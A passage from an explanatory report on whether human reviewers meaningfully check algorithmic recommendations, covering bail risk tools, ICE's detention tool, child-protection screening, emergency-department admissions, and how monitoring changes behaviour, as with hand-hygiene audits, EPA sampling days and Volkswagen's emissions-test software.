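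Both differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation, and the jump at the cutoff was then 6.5 points. Subtracting it removes their effect:

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

Before the law, officers and judges could skip the risk level, and afterwards they had to discuss it. Some of the 6.2 points may therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had heard it before the law, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who heard the level always reacted to it in the same way, they heard it in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9) before the law.

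The remaining 20 per cent could account for part of the effect at the higher cutoff. If *L* is the effect of the "high" label there, the effect of the recommendation is:

6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

*L* is at most 8.1 points, because 80 per cent of *L* cannot exceed the 6.5-point jump before the law. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cutoff got lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient bail in marginal cases by roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

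That range is less certain than it looks because it treats the estimated jumps as exact and relies on less than three months of data from before the law. But a second comparison supports the conclusion that the recommendation had an effect. Albright examined people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low-risk, so the label should have added little information. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting level of 66 per cent.

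Among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, lenient bail rose from 31 per cent to about 46 per cent, so judges still rejected the checklist's recommendation in roughly half of these cases.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. Its officers use a risk tool that once had three possible results: detain, release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed "release" as an option. Hausman found that the share of decisions ending in release then fell from around 10 to around 5 per cent.

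This is a regression discontinuity in time, in which the cutoff is a date instead of a score. People whom ICE processed in late May and in mid-June should be similar, so a sudden change probably comes from the new tool. The main danger is that something else happened around the same date, such as an instruction to supervisors, which would look like an effect of the software. Comparing cases within a few weeks of the date protects against slow trends but not against a second sudden change.

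At the same time, ICE made a second change, altering the tool so that it referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The fall in releases combines the effects of both changes and any changes to the risk scores. Hausman could not separate the scores from the recommendations.

The drop in referrals may matter a good deal. When the tool could still recommend release, officers overrode well over half of those recommendations, so fewer than half led to a release. Removing the recommendations could therefore have cut releases by 5 percentage points on its own only if the tool had been recommending release in more than 10 per cent of cases. According to Defense One (2018), it recommended release in only 0.6 per cent of cases between July 2012 and December 2013. The share could have been much higher by 2017, because ICE revised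 the tool often. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, counted 19 versions. A court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) also says that another option, release on bond, was removed in about February 2015.

Officers' response to the new tool is the best evidence that their review was weak. After the change, the tool recommended detaining many people for whom it would previously have recommended release or referral. Officers who judged each case on its facts would have had to override "detain" much more often to keep releasing the same people. In fact, officers overrode it only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

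A presidential order complicates this reading. Early in 2017, President Trump ordered an end to what he called "catch and release." ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release recommendation to match his order. The working paper *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) finds that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, and argues that the June change to the tool formalized a policy already under way.

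A shift that began in February does not by itself explain a sudden drop in June, but it means the officers were responding to more than the software. They may have followed the new tool because it matched what they already knew their superiors wanted. An unpopular change to the tool, made without political backing, might have had less effect.

The formal policy of human review stayed in place throughout. An auditor who measured the share of cases that an officer had reviewed could have reported the same implementation rate in May and July, even though the number of people released fell by half between those months.

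### Showing the score in some cases and not others

Randomization is the best way to decide which cases come with a score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a pretrial risk assessment in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. Preliminary data showed that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

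This design needs fewer assumptions than one based on a cutoff or a date, but it compares a person's decisions with and without an algorithm, so it cannot show how the algorithm would have done alone. It is also a weak test of nominal review. If the judge and the assessment would have agreed in 90 of 100 cases anyway, even a judge who always followed the assessment would change only 10 decisions. An average effect near zero can also hide changes in opposite directions, such as harsher decisions for some defendants and more lenient ones for others.

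A technical limitation created a rougher version of this experiment in a child protection agency in the western United States. Teams there met in the morning and afternoon to decide which reports to investigate. From December 2021 they had a tool that scored a child's risk of removal from home on a scale of 1 to 20, but the computer system could display the score only in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to estimate the tool's effect.

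The reported effects were small, occurred mainly for low-risk reports, and faded over time. In the fullest model, using the tool was associated with about a 9 percentage point lower chance of investigation for low-risk reports and almost no difference for very high-risk reports.

The comparison is valid only if morning and afternoon teams would otherwise have made the same decisions, and there are reasons to doubt that. Morning teams investigated 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, a gap in the opposite direction from the estimated effect. The two teams also received somewhat different reports. For instance, medical staff were the source of 15 per cent of morning cases and 18 per cent of afternoon cases.

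Researchers normally account for such differences by checking how far apart the two sets of teams were before the tool arrived. The working paper's abstract describes this design, called difference-in-differences, but according to its limitations section, timestamps from the earlier period were too unreliable to tell the two sessions apart. Team leaders could also choose whether to consult the score, and they may have done so in particular kinds of cases. The estimate is therefore much weaker evidence than the random-looking timetable suggests.

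The same study offers a more useful comparison with Kentucky. The tool displayed a coloured risk category but no recommendation, and Haim and Vaithianathan looked for jumps in decisions where one category ended and the next began. They mostly found none. Investigations increased most clearly where orange changed to red, at the start of the highest category, perhaps because people read red as an instruction. Elsewhere, a change of label without a recommendation seems to have had little effect.

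### Why screeners resisted and detention officers followed

Part of the contrast comes from how the results are expressed. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed the outcome in about 5 or 6 of every 100 cases near the cutoff, which was a relative increase of 30 to 40 per cent. The new ICE tool changed about 5 decisions in every 100, which halved releases because they were already rare. In Allegheny County, the uncertain estimate for mistaken flags would amount to about 20 changed decisions in every 100, so the hotline workers do not look especially resistant by this measure.

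The reviewers also faced different kinds of change. When the Allegheny score was wrong, it conflicted with facts the worker could look up. When ICE removed the release option, officers had no factual error to find, and any officer who disagreed with the result was disagreeing with a policy. The Allegheny and ICE findings do not contradict each other, because people can be good at catching factual mistakes in a recommendation and still go along with a change in its purpose.

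Information probably helped the hotline workers. They could open the records that the software had misread, and many had learned the job before the score existed. The researchers suggest both explanations, but they cannot test either with their data because every worker had access to the records. A county could test the value of experience by comparing workers hired before and after the tool's launch, if it assigned them similar cases.

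In the ICE data, officers rejected most recommendations to release people and almost none to detain them. This makes it unlikely that they simply deferred to computers, because they would then have followed both kinds of recommendation equally readily. Something made detention the easier choice, whether that was the officers' own preference or pressure from above.

Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain why they followed "detain" recommendations so closely. Judges do not answer to a supervisor for each bail decision, and he knows of no court where judges almost never override a recommendation to detain. This explanation is plausible, but judges and ICE officers also see different people, use different tools and apply different laws, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of independence.

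Supervision is easier to observe, because the ICE records show supervisors overruling more releases after the change. But how supervisors use their power seems to matter more than whether they have it. Allegheny workers also needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, yet about a third of flagged reports were still not investigated.

Later audits may have given ICE officers another reason to choose detention. According to HSToday, a trade publication, inspectors found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 3 per cent of the people the tool recommended detaining. They sampled 266 of those releases and judged that 71 per cent lacked sufficient justification. An officer who expects to have to justify every release, but not a detention the tool recommended, has an incentive to detain when the tool recommends it.

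Albright explains the Kentucky results by liability, meaning blame for a bad outcome. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, but can answer that the law recommended release. Her data count against one alternative explanation, that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk. Judges already knew the risk level, yet lenient bail increased when a recommendation was added to it.

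Factors other than blame could also explain that result. Judges may have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or some may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The data do not measure how much blame a judge expected. One could look for a larger effect among judges about to face an election, since they would have the most to lose from public anger.

Fear of blame would also fit the other cases. Allegheny hotline workers risk more by ignoring a child who is later hurt than by ordering an unnecessary investigation, and they departed most clearly from scores that were too low. ICE officers risk more by releasing someone who commits a crime than by detaining someone harmless. But a simpler explanation for the Allegheny pattern is that the children whose scores were too low really were at higher risk.

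An experiment could separate the effect of fearing blame from the effect of the information a recommendation provides. The benefits office could promise a random half of its caseworkers that it will take responsibility for any error they make by overriding the software, while the rest remain personally responsible. Both groups would see the same files and recommendations. If the protected caseworkers overrode the software more often, fear of blame must have discouraged the others from doing so.

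## Do the reviewers' changes make decisions better?

A reviewer who changes many decisions can still make them worse. In the benefits office, experts can find this out by re-examining the files.

The right decision in a bail case depends on how the defendant would behave if released, and nobody can find that out if the judge detains them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail judges try to prevent pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or committing a new crime before trial. Researchers can count misconduct only among people judges release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

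In an invented example, a judge and an algorithm consider the same 100 defendants, and each would release 80. The judge's decisions take effect.

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 70 | 8 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 4 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent. The algorithm's rate would be 10 per cent if all ten people in the third row behaved well and 22.5 per cent if none did, so the judge could be better or worse than the algorithm.

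If we assume that those ten people would have behaved like the 70 whom both would release, about one of the ten would commit misconduct, and the algorithm's rate would be about 11 per cent. This assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is if the judge detained them for a good reason that the algorithm does not take into account, such as a threat to a witness.

Reporting the whole range avoids this mistake but may reveal very little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. When they assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in detention, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

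### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues relied on the judges' rotating shifts, which made the assignment of judges close to random among people arrested at about the same time. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

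A strict judge may have a low misconduct rate simply because he or she releases few people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking and merely prefers to release fewer people would get the same result as the algorithm. Any difference comes from ranking people differently:

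Effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The second rate requires an estimate, because no judge released exactly the people with the lowest scores. The researchers estimated it as follows:

1. They took all the defendants with scores below a given cutoff. Because assignment was nearly random, each judge had a similar mix of these people.
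2. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They plotted the 62 judges on a graph, drew the best-fitting straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group.
4. They repeated this for other cutoffs, to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

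For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the line reached 13.8 per cent. If a judge released the same share of defendants and 16 per cent of them committed misconduct, that judge's discretion would have raised the misconduct rate by 2.2 percentage points.

The method assumes the line continues in the same direction up to 100 per cent. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers usually had to extend the line only a little. In a more cautious version, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and tested both best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. The results were similar.

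### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all judges.

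Among the people whom judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. The researchers estimated that if the court had released everyone, the rate would have been 14.7 per cent, with a standard error of 1 point. Choosing whom to release at random would give the same rate, however many people were released. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were, on average, no riskier than those they released, although the 1.2-point gap is only slightly larger than the standard error.

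Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants but raise the number who commit misconduct, because more people would be free to commit it. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct, which is about 13 in every 100 defendants (0.83 × 15.9). If everyone were released, the number would be about 15 in every 100.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which judges made up the 10 per cent. To study what good judges did differently, the researchers formed a broader high-skill group, made up of every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent.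 This group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points higher.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court could not have found its best judges by comparing override rates. They also treated defendants with similar scores and criminal records in much the same way, and experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so one could easily look important by chance.

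The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm did not have. Low-skill judges more often detained people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whom court staff had marked as a threat to others or as having another aggravating factor, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

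Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated events. After they had a case in which a defendant already on pretrial release faced a new charge for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from the earlier case, so this is good evidence that some overrides were mistakes, though it does not show how many.

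### Swapping the judgments of similar cases

A reviewer can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient is taking blood thinners, which the hospital's risk score leaves out, but misjudge other things that the score gets right. Comparing their overall accuracy would not reveal the doctor's extra knowledge.

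Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this kind of knowledge:

1. Pair patients whose recorded characteristics are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count how many of the doctors' decisions about these patients were right.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the two decisions if it comes up heads. Count the right decisions again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, always starting from the real decisions.
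5. Calculate the share of these repetitions in which the decisions were more accurate than the real ones. Ties count as more accurate half the time, at random. This share is the p-value.

If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the recorded characteristics, swapping the decisions between the two patients in a pair should make them less accurate about as often as it makes them more accurate. If swapping usually makes them less accurate, the doctors must have been using other information.

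The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and the researchers compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. They counted an admission as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as right if the patient neither died nor came back to hospital within 30 days.

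In 94 of 100 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the two patients' decisions made no difference to accuracy, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In five of the other six pairs, swapping turned two right decisions into two wrong ones. In the sixth, it did the reverse.

Doctors with no extra knowledge would have had an even chance of getting each of these six pairs the right way round. The probability of getting all six right is 1/64, and the probability of getting exactly five right is 6/64. Counting half of the ties gives a p-value of:

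1/64 + ½ × 6/64 = 4/64, or about 6 per cent

That is suggestive but could be chance. With 1,000 identical pairs, swapping made the decisions less accurate in 42 and more accurate in 2 (p < 0.001). The doctors almost certainly knew something that the nine characteristics did not capture.

The doctors' decisions were right for 55 per cent of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 per cent and missed only slightly more of the patients who needed care. The result therefore does not mean that the doctors decided better than the score overall, and the test does not measure how much their extra knowledge was worth. That knowledge affected accuracy in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because doctors admitted 86 per cent of all patients and so usually made the same decision for both patients in a pair. If most of the knowledge turned out to be about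 blood thinners, the hospital could add their use to the score.

A high p-value would not prove that reviewers add nothing. There may be too few pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ. If the algorithm uses hundreds of characteristics, few cases will be similar enough to pair. Reviewers may also use extra information well in some cases and badly in others, so the effects cancel out. An office that automated its decisions because of a high p-value might lose useful knowledge.

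A low p-value can also mislead if the two patients in a pair are only roughly alike. A doctor who reacts to a small difference in pulse would then seem to have information the algorithm lacks, even though the algorithm also has the patient's pulse. The test also assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes, but admission to hospital may well prevent some deaths.

Exact pairs are rare in complicated data such as X-rays. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead grouped cases that no algorithm of a chosen type could tell apart, and checked whether human judgment helped within each group. In diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, human judgment improved predictions for groups containing nearly 30 per cent of patients. A hospital could use this method to decide which cases to send to a doctor, instead of requiring the same review for every case.

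### The human, the algorithm, or both

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge deciding alone, a judge with an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm deciding alone. It uses interim data from the Dane County experiment, in which a judge saw a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The judge either released defendants without a deposit or imposed cash bail.

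They counted a release as wrong if the defendant went on to commit misconduct, and cash bail as wrong if the defendant would have behaved well without it. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how much it changes. These invented figures show how:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released, then misconduct | 150 | 130 |
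| Released, no misconduct | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Because the cases that came with a recommendation were chosen at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. With the recommendation, the judge released ten more of these people and so must have imposed cash bail on ten fewer. Wrong releases also fell by 20. The recommendation therefore prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

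In the real data, the judge agreed with the algorithm slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate.

The experiment had no cases in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its performance. The case counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues show roughly how. In 943 cases, the judge decided without a recommendation. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm would have recommended cash bail, and in 89 the judge imposed cash bail where the algorithm would have recommended release. Let *m* be the number of the 195 who committed misconduct, which researchers can observe, and *u* the number of the 89 who would have done so if released, which they cannot.

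In the group of 195, the judge made *m* errors and the algorithm would have made 195 − *m*. In the group of 89, the judge made 89 − *u* errors and the algorithm would have made *u*. The judge and the algorithm agreed in all the other cases, so the difference is:

Algorithm's errors − judge's errors = 106 − 2*m* + 2*u*

The most favourable assumption for the algorithm is that *u* is zero. Even then, the algorithm would make more errors than the judge if *m* were below 53, or 27 per cent of the 195. The researchers' method gives a narrower range because it combines the cases with and without recommendations. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, they found that the algorithm alone would make significantly more errors than the judge, particularly by imposing cash bail unnecessarily. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

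This looks like the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found, but the comparisons differ. Angelova and colleagues measure whether judges or the algorithm rank defendants better, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues show what would happen if Dane County followed its algorithm's recommendations as they stand. That algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. Violent crime before trial is rare, so almost any system that imposes more bail will make more errors when both kinds of error count equally. The algorithm might do better if the county set a higher cutoff for recommending bail. The two places also have different judges and algorithms.

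Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the method, because the data are not final. The method also judges cash bail only by what the defendant would have done without it. If someone would miss court with or without bail, imposing bail counts as correct even though it makes no difference to whether they appear.

### Overrides in parole supervision

Studies that compare outcomes after overrides with outcomes after accepted recommendations provide much weaker evidence. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose risk scores were close to a cutoff between recommended supervision levels. Parolees whose officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than those whose officers followed the recommendation. More lenient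 overrides made no significant difference.

The draft describes parole officers as randomly assigned, but the main estimates compare people whom officers chose to override with people whom they did not. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers were stricter with riskier people, so the true benefit should be larger. That is doubtful, because the parolees under stricter supervision had more violent convictions but were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drugs, property crimes and felonies overall.

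Stricter supervision may also prevent crime no matter who receives it. In that case, officers who chose people at random would have produced the same reduction, so the result would not show whether their judgment was good. A better study would compare parolees whose officers often override with parolees whose officers rarely do, provided that parolees really were assigned to officers at random.

### Fairness, mercy and other aims

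These studies mostly judge reviewers by how well their decisions match a measured outcome, but a reviewer may have other good aims. A judge may release a mother to care for her children, knowing she might miss court. If she then misses court, the judge will look like a poor forecaster in the data.

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. By that standard, the judge was wrong to release the mother for her children's sake. But the law does not settle whether judges should be allowed to consider mercy, and breaking the rule out of mercy is a different problem from predicting misconduct badly.

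The researchers also checked whether judges did worse than the algorithm because they had other aims. When misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse, so the result does not seem to come from judges concentrating on the most serious crimes. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct. But more accurate judges also tended to be fairer by this measure, so less accurate judges were probably not giving up accuracy for racial equality. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group the researchers examined, whether defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

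This is a fairly good answer for aims that relate to recorded characteristics, but it cannot rule out mercy for unrecorded reasons, such as a sick parent. Still, mercy does not explain why low-skill judges detained more people after someone else's violent crime, or why they were harsher towards people without a telephone.

The answer is much weaker when a decision has several legitimate aims. In Virginia, for example, judges could consider blame as well as risk when sentencing. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions.

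Even when people agree on the outcome, they may disagree about which errors matter most. In the emergency departments, admitting only patients with scores above 7 would have raised accuracy from 55 to 79 per cent. Few hospitals would prefer that rule, because it would have sent home 27 per cent of the patients who needed care, while the doctors sent home about 1 per cent of them.

The swap test largely avoids this problem. When a swap changes the accuracy of a pair, it either adds one needless admission and one wrong discharge or removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the user choose how much each kind of error counts, but the weights are the same for every defendant, so they can't reflect mercy towards a particular person.

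An organization could collect better evidence by asking reviewers to record why they made each override before anyone knows the outcome. A caseworker might write "the declared income is wrong" or "the rule is too harsh for this family". Experts could check the first claim against the facts. They would have to assess the second by asking whether the policy allows such exceptions and whether the caseworker makes them consistently for families in similar circumstances.

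## How does behaviour change when people know they are being measured?

If a benefits office makes caseworkers write a reason for every override, some may override less often to save time. The office would then have better records of overrides, but the requirement would have changed how often caseworkers make them. This effect is called reactivity, and it can affect any method that lets people know what is being measured.

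Reactivity, the change in behaviour caused by being measured, takes at least three forms. People may work more carefully while someone watches, then go back to their usual habits. An organization may improve the figure that a regulator looks at and little else. Or someone may record that the organization complies with a limit it usually breaks, as auditors in Gujarat did for the plants that paid them.

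Researchers can measure reactivity if they have an instrument that keeps running when the official check stops:

Effect of being watched = conduct while watched − conduct while unwatched

The watched and unwatched periods must be otherwise alike, and people must not react to the second instrument as they do to the first.

### Hand-washing in front of an auditor

Hospitals usually check hand hygiene by sending an auditor to watch staff. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) used an electronic system that logged every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months. The system also tracked the auditors' movements, so the researchers knew which dispensers an auditor could see at any moment.

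| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---:|
| Within an auditor's sight | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| 1 to 5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Same dispensers, the week before | 1.07 |

Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight much more than those out of sight at the same times, so busy periods alone don't explain the increase. Staff also used the dispensers near the auditor less before the auditor arrived, so the popularity of those dispensers doesn't fully explain it either. The increase occurred in hallways, and the researchers found no significant change inside patients' rooms.

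The log counts uses, not the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands, so it doesn't show that compliance more than doubled. Some staff may have cleaned their hands unnecessarily because an auditor was standing there.

Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, came closer to measuring compliance. In two rooms of a Brazilian intensive care unit, they used infrared cameras to detect when staff touched a patient or equipment and should have cleaned their hands. The system recorded compliance of 70.6 per cent when a human observer was present and 40.3 per cent when none was.

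The human observers recorded 64.7 per cent. Subtracting 40.3 from that figure would give a gap of only 24 points, because it would mix a change in behaviour with a difference between instruments. The large gap is surprising because the observers hid their purpose and believed that staff never discovered it. Staff may have guessed, or an extra doctor's presence may have been enough to change their behaviour.

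A hospital can use the gap to correct its official compliance rate. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, tried this in a German intensive care unit, where a student openly watched staff and recorded 70 per cent compliance. Dispensers logged an average of 3.9 uses per patient per hour during the student's visits and 2.6 at the same times on other days. If staff had equally many reasons to clean their hands on both kinds of day, their usual compliance was:

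70 × (2.6 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 47 per cent

The researchers' figure of 53 per cent is based on a 24 per cent drop in dispenser use, although these averages imply a drop of a third. The true figure is uncertain but probably well below 70 per cent. Dispenser use fell back to its earlier level as soon as the student left, so watching had no lasting benefit.

The size of the correction also depends on who is watching. A well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit. If a hospital replaced the specialist with a student, it might wrongly conclude that hygiene had got worse.

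### Air pollution on days without monitoring

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulates, small particles in the air, and penalizes counties that exceed the limits. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites measure only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to study pollution on the other five days.

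He compared 1,193 sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013. The satellite recorded 1.6 per cent more particulates on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Few causes other than the monitoring schedule could produce this pattern, because most human routines follow a seven-day week, and a six-day monitoring cycle falls on every day of the week equally often.

Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured pollutants without a legal limit, mostly on the six-day schedule. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared, although the official calendar continued.

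An average gap of 1.6 per cent is small. If pollution is 100 on the monitored day and 101.6 on each of the five unmonitored days, the true average is 101.3, so the monitor understates it by about 1.3 per cent. But the gap was larger when it mattered more to the county. It exceeded 7 per cent when the county's reading for the previous month was above the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean.

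Local governments probably caused some of this gap. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that governments were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Zou did not observe what factories did each day.

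When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on other days. Counties therefore seem to have reduced pollution on monitored days without shifting it to other days. Residents had slightly cleaner air on the one day in six that was monitored, but even if every reading was accurate, the regulator was left with a misleading estimate of pollution on the other five.

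### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emissions limits in a standard laboratory test. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. A state laboratory also ran the standard test on two of the cars. The table gives the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, as multiples of the legal limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

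| Car | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | Not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 on a hilly route |

Before the road tests, the researchers checked the cars for faults and found none. They started the road tests with warm engines, while the laboratory test included a cold start. Because a cold engine usually emits more, this difference should have made the cars look cleaner on the road.

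WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official notice, which lists the signs the software used, including steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. These signs matched the published test procedure, which was the same every time, so the software could easily recognize a test.

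The laboratory instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the results were wrong as a description of how the cars ran in ordinary use. Repeating the same test more carefully would not have exposed the problem.

The road tests did not prove that anyone had cheated, because hills, traffic and hard acceleration can also raise emissions. Car C, for example, exceeded the limit on a hilly route but did well elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues also warned against generalizing from three cars.

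In July 2026, the High Court in London ruled in a case about 20 sample vehicles from several other manufacturers. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the claimants argued that emissions controls should perform almost equally well in and out of the test. The judge rejected this and required proof that a device was meant to make the car behave differently when it recognized the test. She found no such device in the Ford, Renault and Nissan vehicles, but made some findings against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers intend to appeal.

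### Judges before an election

Being watched can change decisions without improving them. Some American bail judges face competitive elections, and voters may pay more attention to their decisions as the vote approaches. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, asked whether this scrutiny led judges to make better use of an algorithm.

The data cover 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change among these 17 with the change among the other judges.

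Over the whole period, judges released 67 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Just before the election, judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. An auditor who visited in the month before the vote would have overestimated how closely these judges usually followed the algorithm.

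This fits Albright's suggestion that judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind will not lead to more effective use of the algorithm. But the evidence on misconduct is weaker than the evidence on release decisions, because even a useful change could be hard to detect.

The algorithm recommended detention for about 20 per cent of defendants. If judges had cut the release rate in this group from 67 to a hypothetical 57 per cent, they would have detained 2 more of every 100 defendants. Even if half of those people would have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would have fallen by only 1 percentage point. The judges facing re-election heard roughly 900 cases a quarter, few enough that the rate can easily move that much by chance.

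### A target for overrides

Suppose the manager of the benefits office thinks an override rate of 3 per cent is too low and sets a target of 5 per cent. Caseworkers now have to override 20 more recommendations in every 1,000 cases. The easiest way is to pick 20 of the 970 they would otherwise have accepted and override those.

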